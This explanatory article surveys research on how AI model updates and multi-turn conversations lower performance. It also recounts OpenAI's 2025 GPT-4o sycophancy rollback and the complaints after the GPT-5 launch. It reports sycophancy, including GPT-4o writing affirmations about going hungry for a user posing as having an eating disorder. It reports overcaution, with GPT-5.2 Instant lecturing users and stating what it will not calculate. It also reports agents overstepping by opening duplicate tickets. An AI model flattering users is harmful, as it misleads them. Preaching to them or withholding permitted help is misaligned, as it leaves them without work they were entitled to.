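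Ma and colleagues partly controlled for random variation by running each text 20 times at a higher temperature. They found that 63.8% of the regressions were on texts where the model had given the same label every time, so most of the regressions probably came from the change of version.

Cacioli's results also suggest that losses cluster by subject, so whether an update helps a user may depend on what they ask about. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics.

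### One update, two prompts

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well successive models can judge search results. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it exactly matched a human assessor's. Yu and colleagues compared versions within six model families: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. They used two prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM. UMBRELA asks directly for a grade. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the topic, and the grade is derived from those ratings. The questions were the same for all versions in a family.

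The largest loss that Yu and colleagues highlight came with the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. With the direct prompt, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong. This must be a share of all grades, although they describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades, because agreement with the assessors fell by more than 20 points. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered agreement by only about 16 points. About 48% of the old model's correct grades became wrong.

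With the question-based prompt, the same update broke only 11.5% of all grades, and overall agreement rose from 39% to 45% on one set of queries and from 50% to 51% on the other. The direct prompt's collapse looks more like a change in strictness than a loss of judgement, because the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the second. GPT-5 Mini apparently ranked the passages nearly as well as its predecessor but used different cutoffs between grades.

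The question-based prompt was not always safer. The update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke 11.5% of grades under that prompt, compared with 4.8% under the direct prompt. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to diagnose the losses in the Gemini Flash family. It classified 18.3% of the losses under the question-based prompt as cases where the new model reasoned soundly but then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. This figure is rough because they checked only 50 of the diagnoses by hand.

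They only partly controlled for randomness. They ran each Gemini Flash model three times on one set of queries and found that its overall agreement barely changed. This suggests that randomness doesn't explain large changes, but it could still explain small ones, such as the 2.3% of grades that broke between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the four judges. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% flipped, yet no tested model went from beating the reference model to losing to it, or the reverse. The task was different, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from the 2.3%, but much or all of that small loss could be noise.

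### Requirements left out of the prompt

A prompt rarely states everything its author wants. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how changing the model affects the requirements left unstated. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, which were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement, for example, was to warn travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, but the researchers checked the replies against all of them. They used small programs or a language model whose verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time on average.

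Models often do what people want without being told. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their replies. A developer who sees this has no reason to write the requirement down, and may not notice relying on the model to meet it.

Yang and colleagues then compared three snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3. Most updates maintained or improved compliance with a given requirement. But compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o, replies became 48% less likely to be "skimmable" when the prompt didn't ask for this. They also became 14% less likely to mention customer support information. These rates are based on many replies, so random variation is unlikely to explain the large drops.

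Under the definitions used here, such a drop is mainly a behaviour change, because the August snapshot could presumably still write a skimmable reply if asked. But the user would first have to work out what is missing, and may only be able to say that "it used to be better". Chat users probably specify even less than developers do, or spread their requirements over several messages, which causes other problems.

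Writing every requirement into the prompt in advance only partly solves the problem. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19% as a prompt grew longer, especially with smaller models. They had more success with an automatic method that identified the requirements a given model already met by default and stated only the others. A developer would have to repeat that work after each update.

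### Looking for a warning sign

Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might help a developer predict which answers an update will break. The simplest is the new version's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much more probable a reply is under the new one than under the old one. Sheng and Lu rated each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

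No warning signal worked best in every case. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other signals rarely added much. On programming and harder maths, comparisons between versions helped more often, but the best signal varied between updates. These scores apply when the developer already knows which answers the old version got right. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro.

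Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials, because it also lost answers that only the new version gets right. Many of the signals require access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. Developers who use those models can do little except rerun their own tasks.

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026) describes 711 simulated business tasks in which an agent had to look up records, apply a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka, which sells AI evaluation, ran every task five times with each model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5, although it had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 6.7 to 8.7 points lower, depending on the reasoning effort.

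Sol at medium effort did as well as GPT-5.5 on the hardest tasks, so the decline came from the other tasks. Toloka's reviewers read the logs of tasks that had gone from reliable success to reliable failure. In two-thirds of them, the new model had written a wrong value or done too much, for instance by opening a second support ticket after correctly opening the first. A grader that checked only for the correct ticket would have passed some of those runs, much as the lenient grader on IFBench accepted Sol's formatting.

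With five runs per task, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. But Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed something in its serving stack in between.

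## The same task in one message and in a conversation

Most of the tests described so far gave the model a complete request in one message. To measure how much spreading a request over several messages lowers scores, researchers have to give a model the same task both ways. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this with 600 tasks and 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and scores were on average 39% lower in conversation.

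### Splitting a request into pieces

The tasks came from existing single-turn benchmarks. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. Laban and colleagues split it into five pieces, which they call shards. The first shard always gives the general aim, which here is to find out how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight. The other four add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand.

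Each model received the tasks in three forms: the original request, a conversation that revealed one shard per message, and a single message that listed all the shards. The list served as a control because its wording was nearly the same as the conversation's. If splitting the request had lost information or made it confusing, scores would have dropped with the list too. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average with the list, compared with about 61% in conversation. The researchers had already discarded splits for which the list scored below 80% of the original, which partly guaranteed the high list score but also made the comparison fairer.

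GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the shards and chose the one that best fit the conversation so far. If the tested model asked how many snowballs Jay needed, for example, the simulated user could answer. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the shards ran out. A model could therefore make several attempts in conversation but only one in the other two forms, which makes the lower conversation scores more striking. The researchers did not tell the models that more details would follow.

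GPT-4.1 was fairly typical, keeping 62% of its performance:

| Task (GPT-4.1, scores out of 100) | Original request | Shards as a list | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing data from a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
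| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative loss, so a fall from 90 to 55 counts the same as a fall from 20 to about 12. Every model did worse on every task in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, kept 64.5% of its performance, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better at maintaining their performance than the rest.

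In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request in two was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. But both models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, presumably because they could translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones. The problem seems to arise only in tasks where a late detail can change the whole answer.

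### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each form, which let them separate two reasons for a lower average. If N runs of one task produce scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, then:

- average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one. The researchers calculate both for each task and then average over tasks. An example adapted from theirs, with ten tasks and ten runs of each, shows why the average alone isn't enough:

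| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message: solves nine tasks every time and one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Conversation A: solves six tasks every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Conversation B: solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The average falls by 30 points in both conversations. In A, the model can no longer solve three of the nine tasks at all, while in B it can still solve all nine, but not reliably.

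The measured results were much closer to B, with unreliability accounting for most of the loss. Aptitude was 16% lower in conversation than with the original request, while unreliability was 112% higher. A model's good and bad conversations on the same task differed by about 50 points.

These measures are crude when a task has only right and wrong answers. A task that the model solves in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so if a model goes from always solving a task to usually solving it, the whole drop counts as unreliability. The finding means that models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time. Their average score is still lower, so the losses are not just noise that evens out.

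Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original request. But in conversation, unreliability was still about 30 with both the model and the simulated user at 0, so two users with the same problem may have very different experiences of the same model.

### How an early guess spoils the answer

On the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think models fill the gaps in an incomplete request with assumptions, give a full answer, and then rely too heavily on that answer when the user supplies the real details.

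The snowball problem shows how this could happen. When the user first asks how long Jay will need, the user hasn't said how fast Jay works or how many snowballs he wants, so the best reply is to ask. Suppose the model instead waits until the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, then assumes he needs 40 and answers two hours. The user then says that Jay wants 60, and the model changes its answer to three hours, which is correct on the facts so far. Finally, the user mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour.

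A model that starts over would subtract the 8 snowballs that melt each hour from the 20 Jay makes, get a net gain of 12 an hour, and answer five hours. A model that builds on its previous answer of three hours might add the 1.2 hours Jay needs to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in that time, for a total of 4.2. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting while Jay replaces the lost ones. If all the facts had come in one message, the model would have had no three-hour answer to revise.

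Several findings fit this account. Successive attempts at a program or a database query grew longer, as if the models were adding to old answers instead of replacing them. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in conversation than in reply to the original request. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the longest replies had the lowest scores.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a variation in which the simulated user repeated all the shards at the end of the conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 when it received the list of shards in a new chat, 59.1 in the ordinary conversation, and 76.6 in the conversation with the repetition. The last message contained every fact in the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come mainly from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier answers. This supports the researchers' advice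 that users have the model collect everything they have told it and paste the result into a new chat.

The timing figures alone can't show that early answers cause the failures, because models might guess sooner on the problems they find hardest. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tested the idea more directly by training models to wait. They first fine-tuned small open-weight models on conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details and answers only once it has them all. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multi-turn maths from 44.7% to 55.6%.

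They then trained a copy of each model, using the original as its teacher. The original saw the full list of shards, while the copy saw the conversation. Training pushed the copy's token probabilities for the final answer towards those of the original. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in conversation rose to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it had scored with the list before training. The five models reached between 92% and 100% of their original accuracy with the list. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability. Methods that didn't change the weights, such as instructing the model to wait, helped little and sometimes made results worse.

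### Newer models and other kinds of conversation

Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models with a simulated user who adds details, revises earlier ones and switches between related tasks. By the last message, the user's overall request matches the original benchmark question, so the benchmark's own grader can still score the answer. In the main test, each kind of change occurs twice, so a conversation has up to seven user messages.

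| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.1, one message | GPT-5.1, conversation | GPT-5.5, one message | GPT-5.5, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 98.0 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 72.0 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Document search | 49.0 | 34.0 | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| Fixing software bugs | 72.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.1's score of zero reflects the set-up more than its programming ability, because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching and reading code. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84% and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, although these figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks.

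The newer models seem to have largely overcome the original problem on easy maths. When the user only added details, GPT-5.1 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. When the user switched tasks, their scores fell to 87% and 87.5%. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. Its answers were 98% correct with two added details but only 82% correct with two switches, so the model was sometimes solving the wrong problem. The scripts may have caused some of the confusion, since a language model invented the earlier tasks and a person might also wonder which facts still applied after a switch.

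A chat model can break working code when it responds to a follow-up request. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 542 short Python tasks and followed each with seven more requests, such as checking for invalid input, accepting other kinds of input and turning the function into a class. They reran the original task's tests after each reply. GPT-4o's code passed 90.2% of these tests after the first message and 72.4% after the eighth. Across six models, 40% to 73% of tasks ended with a lower pass rate than they started with.

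The researchers classified 384 failures by hand and attributed 56% to conflicts between new and old code, but only 21% to lost context. In the most common error, a new check rejected input that the original task allowed. DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 75.8% to 87.9% when the researchers ran the tests after every message and, if the score had dropped, gave the model one more try from the last working version. Reminding the model of earlier requests helped less. Ma and colleagues did not test putting all eight requirements in one request, so the decline may partly reflect a harder program rather than the conversation.

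*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) shows why such a control matters. Five models answered 948 questions from 238 real exchanges between patients and physicians on Reddit, and GPT-4o graded the replies against the physicians' answers. From the first question to the third, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 72.3 to 47.3.

To test whether the models had been misled by their own earlier mistakes, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' answers. Only Claude Haiku clearly improved, and GPT-5 did even worse on the third question, scoring 50.0. They concluded that most of the decline came from the follow-up questions being harder. The patients' later questions were different tasks, so these figures don't measure the effect of splitting one task over several messages.

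Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, compared 750 questions, each requiring several facts, asked in one message and split across a conversation. They tested ten models with seven methods of searching a document collection before answering. When the search used all the user's messages so far, answer quality was 11.7% lower in conversation. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude hardly changed. Without search, though, good and bad runs both scored about four points lower in conversation and unreliability stayed the same, so unreliability is not always the larger part of the loss.

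Averaged over the seven search methods, scores fell 5.8 points when Handa and Azad put the shards in a list as a control, and rose 0.6 points when they moved from the list to a conversation. Rewording the question made the right documents harder to find, but the conversation gave the system more chances to find them. It also gave the model more chances to answer, because Handa and Azad counted its best attempt. Still, when the system found all the necessary documents both ways, answers scored 11.6 points lower in conversation, so the models also used the documents less well.

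Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points in this study. Llama-3.3-70B led it by 5.1 points on the original questions but by almost nothing in conversation. However, Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled because its best runs improved while its worst runs deteriorated.

### Would a real user get better results?

If a model answered "three hours" before a real user had mentioned the melting, the user would probably object, or at least repeat the missing fact if the next answer ignored it. The simulated user in the original experiment could only move on to the next shard. Laban and colleagues accept that cutting a request into the smallest possible pieces is unrealistic and may be adversarial. Their test with two pieces partly addresses that concern, but it doesn't show what would happen if the user could correct the model.

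They nevertheless believe that their experiment understates the problem. The simulated user always states a clear aim at the start, eventually supplies every necessary fact, and never gives up. Real people often do none of this. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who had to put a complete question to a chatbot passed on all of it only 34% of the time. They also read 200 of the simulated conversations and found that simulator errors had spoiled only about 2% of them, but this check gives little evidence of how real people would have behaved.

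Some of the later studies used even less flexible users. Ma and colleagues sent the same seven follow-up requests for every task, whatever the model had written. Tack and colleagues also used mostly scripted messages, so a model that asked a sensible question might receive an unrelated detail in reply. The medical study had real patients, but they were responding to a physician's answer rather than the model's.

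None of these studies repeated its tasks with real people, so they don't show whether the 39% is too high or too low for ordinary use. The gap itself is much more certain, because the list and the repeated shards both rule out missing information as the main cause. Real products can also reduce performance in ways these experiments leave out, for instance when the harness compacts a long history or, as in Claude Code's stale-session bug, discards part of it.

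### When an update moves the two scores apart

Doing worse on a task in a conversation than in one message is not a regression over time. GPT-4.1 presumably had this weakness on the day OpenAI released it.

An update can change the size of the gap, though. Suppose an old version solves 80% of tasks in one message and keeps 75% of that score in conversation, so it solves 60% there. A new version solves 88% in one message but keeps only 65% of that score, so it solves about 57% in conversation. The company's single-message benchmark would show a gain of eight points, even though the success rate in conversation fell by nearly three. The new version would have to keep at least about 68% of its single-message score to avoid a loss.

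Training that rewards complete and confident first replies could plausibly improve a model's scores on single-turn tests while also making it guess more often when a request is incomplete. Chen and colleagues suggest that standard training encourages early answers, but they did not follow a commercial model through an update to see whether the gap between its single-message and conversation performance grew.

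A new version can lose more of its initial score during a conversation than the old one and still give better answers. In the medical study, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17.0 points on the first question to 8.8 on the third. GPT-5 kept 78% of its initial score and GPT-4o kept 86%, but GPT-5 started far enough ahead that it would have fallen behind only if it had kept less than 67%. On these figures, a patient who switched to GPT-5 would have received better answers throughout, though the advantage would have become less noticeable.

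A few pairs of models in the other studies did move in opposite directions:

| Change | Task | One message (%) | Conversation (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Database queries | 72 → 77 | 66 → 61 | Tack and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Maths | 98 → 99 | 82 → 80.5 | Tack and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Scout | Database queries | 91.1 → 92.7 | 35.4 → 27.1 | Laban and colleagues |
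| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | Maths | 97 → 96.5 | 75.5 → 79.5 | Tack and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before and after training to wait | Maths | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | Chen and colleagues |

None of these results convincingly shows that an update raised single-turn ability and lowered performance in conversation. The GPT-5.2 loss is five answers out of 100, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 later beat both earlier versions, both single-turn and in conversation. The loss on maths between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 is three answers out of 200.

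The Llama result is harder to attribute to chance because each figure averages ten runs on 107 queries. But Scout differs from the older model in size and design, so it was not a simple update. In conversation, Scout did better than the older model on three of the other five tasks.

Rankings of models from different companies can also change, and these changes need the same caution. In the programming study, GPT-4o started 2.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and finished 3.4 points behind. When Ma and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V3 to test remedies, its score on the unchanged first message rose from 87.6% to about 91%, a difference as large as the final gap between the two models.

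The clearest divergence in the table came after Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to wait for missing details. Its accuracy rose by 21 points in conversation but fell by almost 8 when all the shards came in one message. The larger models in their study lost little or nothing on single-turn tests, so the trade-off may be specific to very small models. If a company released such an update, single-turn benchmarks would show a regression even though people who gave details over several messages would get much better answers.

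## GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 2025: updates that passed their tests and displeased users

The two biggest disputes about ChatGPT in 2025 were largely about how the model talked to people, which has no answer key, unlike most of the experiments with split requests. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was too agreeable and withdrew it within days. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable and better at most things that benchmarks measure, but many users wanted the old model back.

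### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release note, OpenAI mentioned better use of memories, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.

Users soon complained about flattery, and some of the replies could have been harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, which it wrote.

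This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, so that its replies look preferable without being better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the April version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

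By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How approval can reward the wrong reply

The April version had new weights. OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o several times since May 2024, fine-tuning it further each time. In part of that training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

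For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight given to approval, the total reward is (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score.

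| Share from approval (w) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Flattery is favored once w is above one third. Two changes that each raised w by 0.2 would therefore look harmless when tested separately but cause flattery when combined.

The approval score in this example is high because users click the button straight after reading the reply. The person with the business plan may be delighted today and lose money in six months, but nobody goes back to change the rating. A rating of one reply also can't show whether the model praises every plan, in which case its praise can't help anyone choose between them. OpenAI similarly said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

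The buttons still have some use because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people can approve of an answer for being correct or for agreeing with them.

### Good results and an uneasy feeling

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests on prepared material, without real users) of maths, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with other users'. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

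Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, though, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the formal evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

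The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI had relied on similar evidence in August 2024, when it said that users tended to prefer an updated version of GPT-4o but that it couldn't tell them exactly how the responses differed.

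One correct warning does not show that testers' impressions are better than measurements, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. In June 2025, automated monitoring caught a problem with a new snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. OpenAI withdrew the snapshot, which was only meant to improve the length of replies, after less than a week because its tools had detected more flagged content.

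The offline evaluations may also have been right about what they measured. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o got worse at maths or coding in April. Users complained, correctly, about a change in behaviour, and their complaints ultimately mattered more than the test results. OpenAI reversed the update after two days of monitoring usage and feedback. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

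### GPT-5 and the broken switch

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI gave no notice period. Once an account had GPT-5, it no longer had the older models, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) lists complaints from Reddit users that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's personality, couldn't complete the same tasks, gave replies that were too short, and had usage limits they reached too quickly. These complaints had different causes, though users could describe any of them as "GPT-5 is worse".

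One cause was a fault in ChatGPT's router, which sent most questions to a fast GPT-5 model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". The day after the launch, Altman wrote that the router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

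In his statement, Altman didn't say how many messages were affected or where they went. Presumably, many hard questions went to the fast model. If so, users did get worse answers, although neither model had lost any ability. This was a product regression. Anthropic had a similar one that month, when it sent some requests for Claude to the wrong servers. A paying user could have checked for it by selecting the reasoning model by hand and repeating the question. A good answer would have suggested that the switch was at fault.

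The fault can't explain complaints about answers from the following week. But Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the router to pick the right model more often, which implies that it was making some poor choices even when it worked. OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was answering. It also doubled the usage limits for Plus subscribers, and on 12 August it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. The complaint about limits was about what people got for their subscription, so it could be assessed without testing the model.

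### What GPT-5 did better

GPT-5 did improve on benchmarks. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 88.9%. The article also reports that GPT-5 trailed other companies' models on some independent tests of abstract reasoning, but this is not evidence of a decline from OpenAI's earlier models.

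OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5's replies were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, on anonymised prompts chosen to represent what people ask ChatGPT and with web search switched on. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but it used realistic requests and compared GPT-5 with the model that people wanted back. The result is fairly strong evidence against a general loss of ability.

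GPT-5's benchmark results are weaker evidence against any particular complaint. OpenAI ran its main benchmark evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a user might experience in ChatGPT. Users whose questions went to the fast model were using a different model from the one tested in those evaluations. A model can also improve on average while failing at some tasks its predecessor could do, so a user who said that GPT-5 failed at a task GPT-4o used to manage could well have been right. GPT-4o was still available through the API, so users could check by giving the task to both models several times.

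### Missing GPT-4o

The complaint about personality was accurate too, because OpenAI had deliberately changed GPT-5's manner. It described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

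The day after the launch, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, it was in the menu for all paying users, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In a post quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025), he said OpenAI was also working on a personality for GPT-5 that would be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The qualifier "to most users" suggests that no single personality would suit everyone.

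A user's missing GPT-4o's warmth doesn't show that GPT-5 is less capable, but a score on AIME, a maths test, doesn't address that complaint either, because the test doesn't measure warmth. The blind votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) are more relevant. GPT-5 was at the top of the site's text leaderboard at launch, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*.

The average visitor to that site liked GPT-5's answers. But the visitors were not comparing GPT-5 with a model they had talked to every day for a year, and a large minority can be unhappy even when the average preference is favorable. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 1% of them strongly preferred GPT-4o, that would have been five million people.

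Some of the losses are hard to classify. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users preferred its conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas off it. GPT-5 may have offered equally good ideas in a drier voice, which would make this a matter of preference, or its ideas may have been worse however the user asked, which would be a loss of ability that maths and coding benchmarks wouldn't detect. One way to test this would be to rewrite ideas from both models in the same voice and have writers judge them without knowing which model produced them. OpenAI's explanation includes no such comparison.

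OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, fifteen days after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. Many of these users felt less rapport with GPT-5.2, partly because of added guardrails meant to detect health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

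The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. It is a share of all users, but only paying users had been promised GPT-4o in their menu, and anyone who could choose it had to select it over the default. The figure does suggest that few people cared enough to keep selecting it.

OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to resist some of these requests, because part of what people missed may have been the agreeableness it was trying to reduce. But warmth and flattery can be separated, at least partly. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, including a supportive one called Listener, and OpenAI said all of them met its internal standard on sycophancy.

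### Preachy replies and dense prose in 2026

The newer models drew complaints about their tone too. According to Entrepreneur, users of GPT-5.2 Instant said that it made them feel "infantilized" by telling them to take a breath when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI agreed in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March announcement of the next version, that the tone could feel "cringe" and that the model was sometimes preachy, and wrote that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

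The announcement includes replies from both versions. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they are not broken. When asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, it first explains at length what it will not calculate, then gives the standard equations anyway. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's speed and the distance. GPT-5.2 Instant evidently knew the physics, so this is a difference in behaviour, but its reply would still have been less useful to an archer.

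In another example, the user asks for the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, and GPT-5.2 Instant names Juan Soto's contract, which he signed the previous offseason. OpenAI says this answer "feels staler", but the problem is one of fact more than one of tone. A user who reported that something was off about GPT-5.2 might have meant the therapeutic tone or a mistake like this, and the two problems would need different fixes.

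Thirteen days after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to remove teasing phrases such as "If you want…" from its replies. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant so that fewer of its answers were too long or full of bullet points.

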